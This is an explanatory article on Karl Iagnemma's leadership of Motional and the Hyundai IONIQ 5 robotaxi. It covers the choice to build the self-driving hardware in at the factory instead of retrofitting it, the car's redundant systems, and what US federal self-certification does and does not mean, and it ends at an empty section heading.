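# Karl Iagnemma, the Hyundai IONIQ 5 robotaxi and federal vehicle safety certification

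## Iagnemma, Motional and the IONIQ 5 robotaxi

Karl Iagnemma is an American roboticist who led Motional, a developer of driverless cars, from 2020 until September 2024. Under him, Motional and its part-owner Hyundai Motor Group turned the IONIQ 5, an electric crossover sold to ordinary buyers, into a robotaxi, a self-driving taxi that passengers summon by phone. They unveiled it in August 2021 and announced in November 2023 that it was certified under US federal safety standards for new vehicles. The car began carrying paying passengers in Las Vegas with nobody at the wheel on 2 December 2026.

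The certification concerns the car. How much a passenger can learn from it about the driving is a separate question, which a phrase like "certified robotaxi" makes easy to overlook.

### Level 4 and the federal standards

SAE International, an engineering society, publishes the scale the industry uses to grade driving automation from 0 to 5. Below Level 4, a human must either watch the road at all times or be ready to take over. At Level 4, the car does all the driving within set limits of place and conditions, with no human needed as a fallback.

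The automated driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that drives the car. Motional supplies this system for the robotaxi, and Hyundai supplies the car, which is otherwise a family crossover.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, writes and enforces the country's vehicle safety standards and can order recalls. States, not NHTSA, license drivers and taxi services, so a robotaxi company in Las Vegas also has to satisfy Nevada's regulators.

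NHTSA's binding rules, the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), set how a vehicle and its equipment must perform in areas such as braking, lighting and crash protection. The manufacturer, not the agency, certifies that a vehicle meets them.

### From MIT to Motional

Iagnemma trained as a mechanical engineer and ran a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that worked on robots for rough terrain, like that crossed by planetary rovers. In 2013 he and Emilio Frazzoli, another MIT roboticist, founded nuTonomy to write software for self-driving cars. Iagnemma was chief executive and Frazzoli was chief technology officer. The company fitted its equipment to small electric cars from other manufacturers, and in August 2016 it began a robotaxi trial with them in Singapore. The trial was for invited riders, and an engineer sat in the driver's seat.

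Delphi Automotive, a large parts supplier, bought nuTonomy in October 2017 and renamed itself Aptiv soon afterwards. Iagnemma stayed on to run Aptiv's self-driving business. In 2018 Aptiv began offering rides in Las Vegas through the ride-hailing company Lyft, using converted BMWs. Each carried a safety operator, an employee behind the wheel who watched the system and could take over.

Aptiv could make most of the parts of a car, but unlike Hyundai it could not make a complete one. In March 2020 the two companies formed Motional, a joint venture they owned equally, with Iagnemma as president and chief executive. Hyundai contributed $1.6 billion in cash and about $400 million in engineering services and other support. Aptiv contributed its self-driving business, including the former nuTonomy and the service in Las Vegas.

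### The car and its promised dates

Late in 2020 Motional signed an agreement with Lyft to put driverless cars on Lyft's network in several American cities. On 31 March 2021 Motional (2021) announced that the car for this service, its next robotaxi, would be the IONIQ 5. It was the company's fifth vehicle platform and the second that it meant to run driverless on public roads. Motional and Hyundai were still integrating the driving system into the first cars, and many months of testing would follow in simulation, on closed courses and in traffic. The company said it would end testing only once it was confident that the cars were safer than a human driver, but it set no threshold for that confidence.

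Motional and Hyundai unveiled the robotaxi on 31 August 2021, a week before they showed it to the public at the Munich motor show. Motional (2021) described it as its first commercial vehicle, a Level 4 car with more than 30 sensors and with backups for functions such as steering, braking and power. "We're focused on mass commercialization," Iagnemma said, and he argued that developing the car with an automaker would make it reliable and affordable to produce around the world. The first public passengers were to ride through Lyft, and the partners gave 2023 as the date for driverless rides.

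IONIQ 5s began carrying Lyft passengers in Las Vegas in August 2022, with operators at the wheel. That December, Motional also brought the cars to Uber under a ten-year agreement that it thought could reach millions of riders (Motional, 2022). Those cars had operators too, and the public driverless service was still due in 2023.

Motional did not open a driverless service to the public in 2023. It did carry passengers that year in IONIQ 5s with no one in the driver's seat, but it selected the riders, and a visitor to Las Vegas could not book such a ride through an app. The difference is easy to miss because "driverless rides" accurately describes both those trips and the public service Motional began in December 2026. A public service is much harder to offer because it has to take requests more or less as they come, at least within its own zones and hours, whereas a company that picks its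 riders can also pick the hour, the route and the weather.

By November 2023, when the partners announced the federal certification, they were promising commercial driverless service for 2024.

### Aptiv withdraws and Iagnemma leaves

At the end of January 2024, Aptiv told its investors that it would put no more capital into Motional. That spring, Hyundai invested $475 million directly in Motional and paid Aptiv about $448 million for part of its stake. Aptiv's holding of the common shares fell from half to roughly 15 percent, giving Hyundai control of what had been an equal partnership.

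In May, despite the new funding, Motional postponed its driverless launch from 2024 to 2026, suspended its commercial operations and cut about 40 percent of its staff. The Next Web's *Uber relaunches Motional robotaxis in Las Vegas* (2026) calls the restructuring "brutal", while Transport Topics' *Uber Relaunches Robotaxi Service in Vegas* describes the decision more mildly, as one to "de-prioritize" commercial deployment.

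Aptiv's exit can explain only part of the delay, because Motional had already missed its 2023 target when Aptiv stopped funding it. A shortage of money may well have caused Motional to miss the 2024 date. The most likely cause of the earlier miss is that the driving system was not ready for the general public, though Motional did not put it that way.

Iagnemma stepped down in September 2024 and went on to run Vecna Robotics, a Massachusetts company whose self-driving vehicles move pallets around warehouses. Laura Major, then Motional's chief technology officer, replaced him on an interim basis. Motional later appointed her president and chief executive, with responsibility for overseeing the development of its AI and launching the driverless commercial service in 2026.

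### The return to Las Vegas

The cars returned to public service on 13 March 2026, this time through Uber. Bloomberg Government's *Uber, Hyundai-Backed Motional Relaunch Robotaxi Service in Vegas* (2026) reported that someone who ordered an ordinary Uber in Las Vegas might get a Motional IONIQ 5 at no extra cost, with a safety driver behind the wheel. Pickups and drop-offs were limited to some of the big hotel-casinos on and near the Strip, the Town Square shopping district by the airport, and downtown. Transport Topics noted that riders could not request a robotaxi outright but could improve their chances of being sent one. Motional expected to remove the safety drivers by the end of the year.

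In *Motional Robotaxis Now Available on Uber in Las Vegas*, Major (2026) called this a "supervised service phase" intended to collect customer feedback, and wrote that the company had given the public more than 130,000 rides by then. At the 2021 unveiling, Motional had already claimed to have carried "hundreds of thousands of consumers" on the Lyft network in Las Vegas alone. Both figures can be right if the older one counts passengers and the newer one counts trips. Trips are the better measure of the company's experience running a taxi service, and the great majority of them had an operator in the car.

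Motional also ran cars in the city with no one in the driver's seat before it let the public ride in them. It told residents they might see one pulling up at a hotel or passing the Fremont Street Experience, the covered pedestrian mall downtown.

The public driverless service opened on Wednesday, 2 December 2026, and for the first time anyone with the Uber app might get a car with no one in the driver's seat. Nam (2026), in *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas*, treats the opening as the end of a pilot that had run with safety operators since 2022. TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026) calls it the first commercial autonomous ride service that either Hyundai or Motional had operated, which is true only if one excludes services with a human at the wheel.

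Dnistran reported in *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless* that the service launched with only "a handful of vehicles," running from noon to 10 p.m. every day. They serve pickup zones at casinos on the Strip, downtown venues, and some shopping and community districts. The fare is the same as for a ride with a human driver. Uber tells riders when they are matched with a driverless car, and they can decline it and wait for a human driver. Motional has no app of its own, so riders can book only through Uber. Lyft is not part of the launch, although the partners first planned the car for its network.

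With four weeks left in the year, a Motional spokesperson told Dnistran that the company wanted hundreds of robotaxis running across Las Vegas and Pittsburgh by year-end. The target includes cars used for testing and development, and Pittsburgh, where Motional does its research, has no date for driverless service. The target therefore doesn't show how many cars will be open to passengers.

Robotaxis are expensive upfront, and TechSpot points out that one working close to 24 hours a day recovers that expense much faster than one that stands idle. Motional's cars are open to the public for only ten hours a day. The company plans to extend the hours and add cities, but Major declined to say which cities come next.

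Focal News' *Motional, Uber launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2026) traces the launch to a decision in August by the Nevada Transportation Authority, which regulates taxis and ride-hailing in the state. The authority approved Tesla's robotaxi business, Alphabet's Waymo and Uber's subsidiary Aviari Services to charge for driverless rides around Las Vegas. In the first year of their permits, Aviari and Waymo may each run up to 1,000 vehicles, and Tesla may run up to 5,000. Before putting cars into service, the companies must provide inspection documents, carry insurance, file their rates and give local emergency services a 24-hour contact. They must also report crashes.

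Zoox, which Amazon owns, had paying customers in Las Vegas before Motional did. It began charging for driverless rides there in August 2026, and Waymo followed in September, according to TechSpot. By then, Waymo operated in 15 American cities.

On 3 December, the day after the launch, Hyundai's executive chair, Chung Euisun, told reporters that the group was behind Tesla and Chinese carmakers in self-driving but could catch up in about two years. Nam quotes his explanation: "There were slowdowns in cooperation between hardware and software developers." Chung said that a traditional automaker had its own ways of thinking, and that reconciling the two sides had taken time. He was talking about the whole group, so the remark is only indirect evidence about Motional. Still, he was describing a difficulty in the kind of cooperation that Iagnemma's robotaxi depended on, since a carmaker and a software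 company developed the vehicle together.

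## Why build on a production car instead of a retrofit

The earlier robotaxis of nuTonomy and Aptiv were retrofits, made by adding sensors, computers and controls to finished cars. The IONIQ 5 robotaxi is production-integrated, which means Hyundai designs the self-driving hardware into a version of its mass-market car and installs it during manufacture. Iagnemma argued for this approach in statements over four years, and by the last of them he claimed noticeably less for it.

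### Iagnemma's argument

In 2020 Iagnemma argued that a serious competitor in driverless cars needed good software, close integration with a carmaker and a lot of capital. The argument suited him, since the joint venture with Hyundai had just given him the last two, but it was also plausible. nuTonomy had shown that a small software company could get a car to drive itself with an engineer in the driver's seat. Removing the engineer requires brakes and steering that keep working after a fault, which software companies do not make.

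By the time Motional unveiled the car, Iagnemma was arguing mainly that working with Hyundai made the robotaxi safe and affordable. Safety depends on parts deep inside the car, which the carmaker controls, while cost depends largely on how many cars the company builds. Suppose that designing the self-driving hardware into a production car costs $50 million. That comes to $5,000 per car if the company builds 10,000 robotaxis, but $500,000 per car if it builds only 100, in which case it would probably have done better to buy finished cars and bolt the equipment on. A week after the unveiling, in *The IONIQ 5 Robotaxi* (2021), Motional tied its long-term success to low cost and counted on Hyundai's experience of mass production to achieve it.

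Iagnemma talked more about the partnership than about retrofits, but his colleagues explicitly contrasted the robotaxi with a retrofit. In *How Motional Built Our Next-Generation Robotaxi in Less Than a Year* (2021), Joaquin Nuno-Whelan, then Motional's vice president for hardware, promised that passengers would find no "bolt-on brackets" on the car, because the factory would install all the hardware. In *Laura Major, President and CEO of Motional* (2026), Hyundai Motor Group likewise described the robotaxi as "not a conventional vehicle retrofitted with autonomous technology after the fact".

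By May 2024 the car was in production, but Motional was postponing its launch by two years. In a letter titled *A New Path for Motional* (Motional, 2024), Iagnemma explained that driverless vehicles would enter the market when the technology had evolved and, "just as importantly", when the business case was clear. He called large-scale deployment "a goal for the future, not the present". He still praised the IONIQ 5 robotaxi, so he had not given up on the platform. But in 2021 he had presented manufacturing with Hyundai as the way to an affordable robotaxi business, and Motional still had no such business after the car went into production.

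### From the sensors to the brakes

The robotaxi keeps most of the production IONIQ 5, including its flush door handles, fast charging and luggage space. Unlike Tesla's planned Cybercab, it also keeps the steering wheel and pedals, as InsideEVs noted in 2026.

Hyundai and Motional spent months deciding where to put the sensors. Long-range lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light, covers the full circle around the car and reaches up to 300 meters down the road. Short-range lidar covers the area close to the car. Radar measures distance with radio waves and works better in bad weather. Cameras can identify objects and detect the color of a traffic light. The sensors' fields of view overlap, so the car still has coverage on all sides if one sensor fails or something blocks it.

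When a sensor gets dusty, the car cleans it with air and water. A driverless car can hardly do without this in Las Vegas, where Motional has driven through sandstorms, because nobody will be on board to wipe a lens.

An onboard computer, which Nuno-Whelan compared in power to a small server farm, combines the sensor data into a three-dimensional picture. The software locates the car on a stored map, tracks the vehicles and people nearby, predicts where they will go and plans a path among them.

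A retrofitter can do much the same up to this point. The difference begins when the car has to carry out the plan, which it does through the drive-by-wire interface, the electronic connection that lets software operate the car. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) explains that Motional's software issues commands, which the IONIQ 5's own control system translates into instructions for the steering, brakes and motors. If the car loses contact with the control unit that links the two systems, it reports the loss so that the driving system can bring it to a stop. If the backup connection fails too, the car can trigger braking itself.

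Behind the interface, the car has redundancy, meaning independent backups that take over when the main systems fail. Hyundai claimed at the time of the unveiling that "every system" had a backup, then named four: brakes, steering, communication and power. The shorter list is more reliable. Motional's 2026 assessment supports it and adds steering-angle sensing, which the car needs to measure how far its wheels have turned.

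It is less clear who deserves credit for these backups. Motional credited itself in its unveiling announcement, but Automotive Testing Technology International quoted Woongjun Jang, head of Hyundai's Autonomous Driving Center, as saying "we have applied various redundancy systems". In the 2026 assessment, Motional places the duplicate steering, brakes and power supplies in Hyundai's vehicle platform, which fits Jang's version better. It also fits Iagnemma's argument, which depends on the carmaker doing something Motional could not easily do itself.

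Hyundai builds the robotaxi at its Innovation Center in Singapore, a plant that opened in November 2023 with an announced capacity of 30,000 cars a year. Cars there move between small work cells instead of along one conveyor, which makes it easier to build an unusual model in modest numbers. Workers install the self-driving hardware during assembly, and the sensors are calibrated before the car leaves.

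Calibration gives the computer each sensor's exact position and direction. The tolerances are tight because a small error in angle causes a larger error in position at longer distances. If the computer is wrong by half a degree about the direction of a lidar unit, it will place a car 300 meters away about 2.6 meters to one side of its true position, which is most of a lane's width. A factory can position every sensor with the same tools and check each car against the same targets. A good retrofitting workshop can do this too, but it has to start with a body that somebody else designed and drilled.

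Much of the IONIQ 5 robotaxi's early record comes from prototypes that were not built on that line. Motional said in March 2021 that its own engineers were adding the technology to the first cars, and the robotaxis that carried Lyft passengers in 2022 were built before commercial production began in Singapore. In November 2023, Motional said that it had tested a limited series of prototypes for over a year and that the first production cars had just reached the United States.

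Motional also described the robotaxi in 2021 as "built from the ground-up to be fully driverless". This is hard to reconcile with its steering wheel and the body it shares with a crossover sold to families, and nobody designing a driverless taxi from scratch would have planned it around a driver's seat. Five months earlier the company had written, more accurately, of the "transformation" of the IONIQ 5 into a robotaxi. The "ground-up" claim is defensible in a narrower sense, because by Nuno-Whelan's account Motional began fitting its hardware into Hyundai's new architecture at the earliest stages of pre-production, when wiring and mounting points could presumably still be changed. A retrofitter usually gets the car after those decisions have been made.

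### When the main brakes fail

The strength of the safety claim is easiest to judge from a single fault, such as failing brakes. Carmakers design ordinary braking systems on the assumption that a driver can press the pedal, so the driver is part of the backup. When the pedal goes soft, the driver feels it, presses harder, and perhaps pulls the parking brake and steers for the shoulder.

A robotaxi's main braking system might fail while it is carrying one passenger in the back at 35 miles an hour, or about 16 meters per second. These figures are illustrative, because Motional describes its response to such a failure in general terms, without speeds or distances.

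The car must first detect the fault. It continuously monitors its safety-critical components and generates a fault code when a reading goes beyond a set limit. The driving system then evaluates the code. The car travels about 1.6 meters for every tenth of a second this takes.

If the main brakes fail, the second braking system takes over. It needs its own power supply and communication line, since a blown fuse or cut cable that disabled the main brakes might otherwise disable the backup too. It also needs enough force. Braking fairly hard, at 6 meters per second squared, the car would stop in about 20 meters. With a backup that braked only half as hard, it would need about 41 meters.

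Meanwhile the driving system starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a safe stop automatically. Depending on the road, the car may slow down and pull over or stop where it is. It then stays there, preserves its data and does not drive itself again until someone has reviewed the fault and cleared it. A remote operator can suggest a new path to a robotaxi that meets a flooded road, but that advice cannot replace a brake.

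A separate automatic emergency braking system, with its own sensors and control hardware, runs throughout to prevent a forward collision if the main driving system misses something. It too needs working brakes, so it does not replace the second means of stopping.

A retrofitter could add the fault-monitoring software for its own sensors and computer without much help. It could also fit a motor that pushes the brake pedal, as builders of experimental self-driving cars have often done, but this would be no backup if the brakes themselves failed. A true second brake system has to work with the car's stability control, hydraulics and electrical supply, and the carmaker and its suppliers hold the designs and software for those. The same is true of a second steering motor. Automatic braking when communication fails is even harder to add, because it has to run on the carmaker's side of the interface.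 Iagnemma was right that a driverless car needs a carmaker's cooperation for these parts.

### Waymo's workshop and GM's assembly line

A robotaxi company can cooperate with a carmaker without fitting everything on the carmaker's line, however. Waymo has grown far larger than Motional this way. It built its fleet mainly with the Jaguar I-Pace, an electric car that arrives finished at a plant in Mesa, Arizona, where Waymo and the contract manufacturer Magna add the driving system. *Hyundai's answer to the EV slowdown* (Popa, 2026) put Waymo's fleet at about 4,000 vehicles.

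Waymo's next car is an even better test, because it is also an IONIQ 5. Hyundai builds it in Georgia with redundant steering and braking, which are hard to add later, and Waymo's own system, including the sensors and computer, is added afterwards in Arizona. By the usual definition this is still a retrofit, but Hyundai has prepared the car for it, and it seems to provide most of the safety benefit that Iagnemma claimed for full integration.

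The remaining advantages of Motional's method are consistency and less labor. Fitting a sensor during assembly avoids taking apart a finished interior to run cables through it, and one company is responsible for the whole build. These advantages are significant at high volume, but they can't matter much at Motional's present volume, and Waymo has put thousands of robotaxis on the road without them.

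General Motors built self-driving cars on a production line years before Hyundai did. In 2017 its workers in Orion Township, Michigan, made more than 100 self-driving Chevrolet Bolts for its subsidiary Cruise on the same line as ordinary Bolts. Because of that history, Iagnemma's 2024 letter would be much harder to defend if it didn't specify the production system when it calls the IONIQ 5 robotaxi the first fully integrated Level 4 vehicle "to be mass-produced with a smart, flexible cell-based production system".

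Cruise went on to run a driverless service in San Francisco with factory-built Bolts. In October 2023 a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of one of the Bolts. The Bolt hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Building a driving system into a car at the factory makes the car more likely to do what the software commands, even when the command is wrong. In this crash the software misjudged what had happened, and the car's steering and motors carried out the pull-over it had commanded as a safety measure.

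### Early choices and inherited faults

In a production program, a company also has to choose its hardware early. Nuno-Whelan presented this as a discipline: late changes raise costs and cause delays, so Motional kept to its choices and worked on software instead of integrating and testing new components. The team finished the design in less than a year, which would have been difficult if it had still been debating which sensors to use.

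That discipline becomes a bigger disadvantage when the launch slips. Motional settled the main hardware in 2021, so the design was about five years old when the driverless service opened. Major told Hyundai Motor Group that between those dates Motional rebuilt its driving system around what it calls Large Driving Models, AI models that learn to drive from large amounts of data. Lidar and computer chips also improved a good deal over that period. Motional could replace a computer between production batches, but each change to a factory-installed part requires new engineering and testing with Hyundai. Waymo faces some of the same work, but it can put its sixth-generation system into more than one kind of vehicle without waiting for a carmaker to revise its assembly process.

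The base car has also had defects. Hyundai recalled American IONIQ 5s in March and November 2024 because of the integrated charging control unit, which, among other jobs, keeps the 12-volt battery charged. If the unit failed, the battery could run down and the car could lose drive power on the road. The November recall covered about 145,000 Hyundai and Genesis electric cars, including IONIQ 5s from the 2022 to 2024 model years. It is uncertain whether the recalled cars included any robotaxis, which share the platform but come from a different plant.

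The fault matters for a robotaxi either way, since low-voltage power runs its computers and controls. Motional's guide for emergency crews reprints Hyundai's pages on the electrical system and adds that the self-driving equipment does not change that information. A second power supply should let the car stop safely after a charging failure if the two supplies do not depend on the same charging unit. Hidden weak points shared by backup systems are a familiar engineering problem, and a list of duplicated systems can't rule them out.

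The recalls are a weaker objection to Iagnemma than they look, though, because a retrofitted IONIQ 5 would contain the same charging unit. The base car also has well over 100,000 ordinary owners, who will expose a rare defect much sooner than a small robotaxi fleet would, and Hyundai then has to find a remedy. A taxi designed from scratch would have its own defects, and there would be far fewer cars in which to discover them.

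### The need for a cheaper successor

The cost claim has held up less well than the safety claim. AiSeek's *Motional starts driverless Uber robotaxi service with fewer than two dozen vehicles* (2026), a digest of news coverage, reports that Motional expects to expand in Las Vegas in 2027, but that rapid growth depends on cheaper sensors and computing and on a next-generation vehicle platform that Motional expects to develop with Hyundai. Motional had introduced the IONIQ 5 robotaxi as the car for mass commercialization, but now regards it as closer to an interim step toward that car.

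CFi.CN's *Motional AI加持现代制造 加速Robotaxi规模化* (2026), a short Chinese news item about Motional combining AI with Hyundai's manufacturing to speed up growth, also attributes the earlier pause to cost. By this account, the technology could already operate safely but was too expensive to expand at a profit. That probably overstates the technology's readiness, since Iagnemma wrote in his own letter that it still had to evolve. The article does agree with what he wrote about the business case, and it suggests that building the car on Hyundai's line had not made the robotaxi cheap enough.

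Iagnemma's defenders can fairly reply that nobody has tested the cost argument at the volume it assumes. Few cars were ordered because the software wasn't ready, so factory production could not lower the price. Other companies' robotaxis are expensive too. Popa cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $125,000 for Waymo's Ojai, a purpose-built robotaxi that is supposed to be Waymo's cheaper option. Sensors and computers account for much of the cost of such vehicles, and installing them in a factory instead of a workshop does not make the components cheaper.

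The partnership may still prove useful for the next vehicle. CFi.CN reports that Motional gets early access to the technology of Hyundai's future platforms and shares data with the group's driver-assistance division. If Hyundai eventually puts similar sensors and computers into cars for private buyers, those components should become cheaper than robotaxi orders alone could make them.

Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, said in September 2026 that the company would build "tens of thousands" of IONIQ 5s for Waymo and that its robotaxi manufacturing was already profitable. Production on that scale should make redundant brakes and steering cheaper for every customer that uses them, including Motional. But it would also give Motional's largest competitor the benefit of Hyundai's factories, which Iagnemma had counted on as an advantage for his own company.

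## What federal certification means and what Motional claimed

Motional and Hyundai called the robotaxi "certified" in November 2023. Manufacturers in the United States certify their own cars, which is called self-certification, so the word did not mean that a government inspector had examined and passed the car.

### How a manufacturer certifies a car

The U.S. Code prohibits anyone from selling or importing a new car that fails to meet the applicable safety standards or lacks a certification. The manufacturer largely decides how to determine whether a car complies. Zoox (2022), Amazon's robotaxi company, described the rules in a letter to NHTSA that drew on the agency's own interpretations. A manufacturer may run the test described in a standard or a different one, or rely on computer simulation, engineering analysis or technical judgment. It does not have to send NHTSA any results, and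 NHTSA does not issue approvals.

The manufacturer then attaches a permanent label to the car, usually by the driver's door. The label has the manufacturer's name, the date of manufacture, and a statement that the car conforms to all applicable standards in effect on that date.

Under the U.S. Code, a manufacturer may not certify a car if, using reasonable care, it would have reason to know the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. NHTSA also checks some cars after they go on sale. It can buy and test them, investigate the manufacturer and order a recall. A car that meets every standard can still need a recall, because the agency's powers also cover safety defects, such as the charging fault in the IONIQ 5s that Hyundai recalled in 2024.

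For emissions, by contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews an application and issues a certificate before a manufacturer can sell a car. In its 2026 self-assessment, Motional described the robotaxi as "certified to applicable FMVSS and EPA standards", using "certified" for both a company's own declaration and a government approval.

The law is written around sales, but robotaxi companies usually keep their cars, so it fits them awkwardly. Zoox pointed out that it had no dealer to certify its vehicle to, though it attached a label anyway. The statute also bans importing uncertified cars, so this problem does not arise for a car built in Singapore. Hyundai's robotaxi could enter the United States only if someone had certified it or if it had an exemption, which is NHTSA's permission to sell or operate a limited number of vehicles that do not meet a standard. The agency can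 grant exemptions for research and demonstrations, among other purposes, but a company planning a large taxi fleet would much rather have a certified car.

Hyundai and Motional started from the ordinary IONIQ 5, whose design already met the standards, but they still had to consider what the self-driving hardware changed. Extra weight lengthens stopping distances, which the brake standard limits. Weight on the roof also raises the center of gravity, which affects the electronic stability control test. New equipment can block the driver's mirrors or obscure the lamps. In a crash, rear passengers could hit their heads on the screens that Motional mounts in front of them. Equipment that draws power from the high-voltage battery must not defeat the protection against electric shock after a collision.

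### A roof lidar and two extra lamps

A company might want to add a lidar unit to the roof of an IONIQ 5 and two rear lamps that signal to other road users that the car is driving itself. The legal duties depend on who installs these parts.

If Hyundai fits the lidar and lamps on its production line, it certifies the whole car with them installed, and the car leaves the factory with one certification label. The lighting standard allows additional lamps only if they do not impair the required ones, so Hyundai has to make sure that the new lamps don't make the brake lights or turn signals harder to see. It also has to make sure that the car still brakes and corners as the standards require with the added weight on the roof. It can do this by testing or, if the change is small enough, by calculation.

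Suppose Hyundai finishes and certifies an ordinary IONIQ 5, and a workshop adds the parts before the first customer buys it. Under federal regulations (49 CFR Part 567), the workshop is an alterer. Hyundai's label stays on the car, and the workshop adds a second label with its own name and the date of the work, certifying that the altered car still conforms to the standards its work affected. The workshop takes no responsibility for the side airbags, for example, if its work could not affect them. The regulations make an exception for readily attachable parts such as mirrors and tires, but a lidar unit with cables running through the roof would be hard to fit into that exception.

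If a robotaxi operator buys the finished car first and adds the parts afterwards, nobody has to certify it again or sign a new label. But the U.S. Code forbids manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses to "knowingly make inoperative" any device or design element installed to meet a standard. A repair shop would break this rule if it mounted the new lamps over the high-level brake light, but not if it left the required equipment working.

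The statute does not list owners, but the ban probably still covers an operator that works on its own cars if it also builds driving systems, because the law counts companies that make vehicle equipment as manufacturers. The ban also continues to apply after a car leaves the factory. Motional could not, for instance, send its certified robotaxis a software update that it knew would disable their stability control.

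Hyundai and the alterer would each have declared in writing that the car met the standards with the lidar on its roof, while the operator would have declared nothing. This is a legal advantage of production integration, but it concerns accountability more than engineering, since all three cars could be equally safe.

### "One of the first"

Motional (2023) called the IONIQ 5 robotaxi "one of the first" Level 4 vehicles certified under the federal standards. Iagnemma said Motional and Hyundai had developed a robotaxi that "meets rigorous federal standards and is ready for mass commercialization". He also said the certification reflected the car's testing program, its safety and reliability, and the sophistication of its autonomous technology.

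Certification means that a car meets federal safety standards, so it supports only that part of Motional's claim. A car can be certified without any autonomous technology, and the standards include no test of how well a computer drives. The claim that the robotaxi was ready for mass commercialization was a business judgment, and Iagnemma withdrew it within six months when he called large-scale deployment a goal for the future.

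KED Global's *Hyundai Motor's IONIQ 5 robotaxi passes US driver's license test* (2024) later changed the claim from "one of the first" to "the first". The Korean outlet was reporting on a Hyundai promotional film in which a driving examiner rode through Las Vegas in the robotaxi and gave it a perfect score. The article said the successful test "also marks the first time" that a Level 4 vehicle had received FMVSS certification. The test was unrelated to the certification, which Motional had announced four months earlier. Driving examiners take no part in FMVSS certification.

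Major (2025), in *How Motional is Accelerating Scale, Affordability and Safety with Large Driving Models*, called the car an "FMVSS-certified fully driverless vehicle". The car was certified and Motional had run it without a driver, but the phrase is misleading if read to mean that the certification covered driverless operation. Hyundai's *How Motional's Robotaxi is Making Driverless Vehicles a Safe, Reliable and Accessible Reality* (2026) described the robotaxi and its systems as "developed to" the standards, which is a weaker claim because engineers can develop a car to a standard without anyone certifying it. This was probably a publicist's loose wording rather than a retreat, because Motional has continued to call the car certified.

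Motional's 2026 self-assessment is harder to interpret. It describes the robotaxi as certified on one page, but seven pages later it applies "FMVSS certified" to the base vehicle platform into which Hyundai and Motional incorporate the driving system. Both descriptions can be true, but certification of the base vehicle alone would not make the robotaxi certified, because a certification belongs to an individual finished car. Hyundai's label on a family IONIQ 5 does not cover a robotaxi built in Singapore. The same page of the assessment supports the reading that the robotaxi itself is certified. It describes the self-driving parts as being installed on the production line, so Hyundai does not first finish and certify an ordinary car and then hand it over for conversion.

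None of these statements names the company that certified the finished robotaxi. Regulations require the label on the car to name the company that actually assembled it or a corporation that controls that company. Hyundai owns the plant. Motional had its own team there, but the team's announced jobs were diagnostics, software, calibration and validation, which do not amount to assembling a car. Hyundai is therefore the likely certifier, though neither company has said so publicly.

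Whether the robotaxi was among the first certified Level 4 vehicles depends on what counts. NHTSA does not certify cars by level of automation, so it has no official list of the first ones. Waymo had been carrying the public without drivers since 2020, in cars that started out as ordinary certified vehicles and kept their steering wheels and pedals. If a certified base car is enough, Motional was years behind Waymo. If the manufacturer must have certified the car with its self-driving hardware already installed, far fewer vehicles qualify. GM's factory-built Bolts probably do, and Cruise was charging passengers to ride in them by 2022. Zoox also certified its vehicle in June 2022, although that certification did not last. Motional's robotaxi can defensibly be called "one of the first" under the narrower definition, but not "the first" under either.

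### What Zoox went through

Motional could make its claim with little difficulty because the IONIQ 5 kept its steering wheel and pedals. Zoox's vehicle has neither. It has no front or back in the usual sense, and its passengers sit facing each other.

Zoox nevertheless tried to certify it as an ordinary passenger car. It told NHTSA that it had assessed 20 of the applicable standards using the agency's published test procedures, and another four using those procedures with small changes. For three more, it devised its own way of applying the controls because there was no pedal for a tester to press. Where a standard seemed to require equipment for a human driver, Zoox interpreted the requirement according to its purpose. NHTSA had accepted similar reasoning in 1999, when it allowed a hybrid car whose engine restarted by itself. A 1968 rule, read literally, forbade this, but the design still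 served the rule's purpose.

NHTSA ordered Zoox to explain its certification in September 2022 and opened an investigation in March 2023. In a one-page notice, *ODI Resume* (2023), the agency wrote that it would examine how far Zoox had relied on its own test procedures and on deciding that some standards did not apply. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), three NHTSA employees then went to a Zoox facility in Las Vegas with calipers, a ruler, scales and masking tape, and found apparent violations of eight standards, including missing brake pedals, mirrors, windshield wipers and defoggers.

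In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicle in good faith under a reasonable reading of the standards, but still asked for permission to run a demonstration. NHTSA agreed in August 2025. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), one condition was that Zoox cover or remove every statement that the vehicle complied with all the standards.

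NHTSA had the better legal case. As the law firm Crowell & Moring explains, the brake standard requires a foot-operated pedal for the main brakes, and it is difficult to interpret that requirement as allowing a vehicle without one. Zoox's argument about purpose was still sensible, and NHTSA has since adopted much of it as policy by proposing to drop the requirement.

The demonstration exemption did not cover a taxi service that charged fares through Zoox's app. For that, Zoox needed a commercial exemption, which NHTSA (2026) granted for two years from 31 July 2026. The commercial exemption covers parts of eight standards, including those for lighting, rear visibility, brakes and crash protection. To grant it, NHTSA had to find that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that complied with the standards. For example, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too*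 (2026), the agency asks whether the vehicle stops as quickly as a car with a brake pedal.

Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year under the exemption. Carrier Management (2026) reported that Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public and must give NHTSA extra reports on crashes and inappropriate stops. NHTSA also controls the service's growth through operating authorizations, which it can expand as the technology matures. A certified IONIQ 5 has no federal cap on production and needs no such authorization.

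Zoox began offering paid rides about four years after its certification. The regulator was not responsible for all of that delay, since Zoox was still developing its driving system and carried passengers for free during part of the period. General Motors ended work on the Origin, its own vehicle without manual controls, in 2024, and Transport Topics lists regulatory uncertainty among the reasons.

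Hyundai and Motional avoided all this by keeping the steering wheel and pedals. Even so, Zoox was charging for rides in Las Vegas about four months before Motional opened its driverless service there.

### The 2026 rule changes

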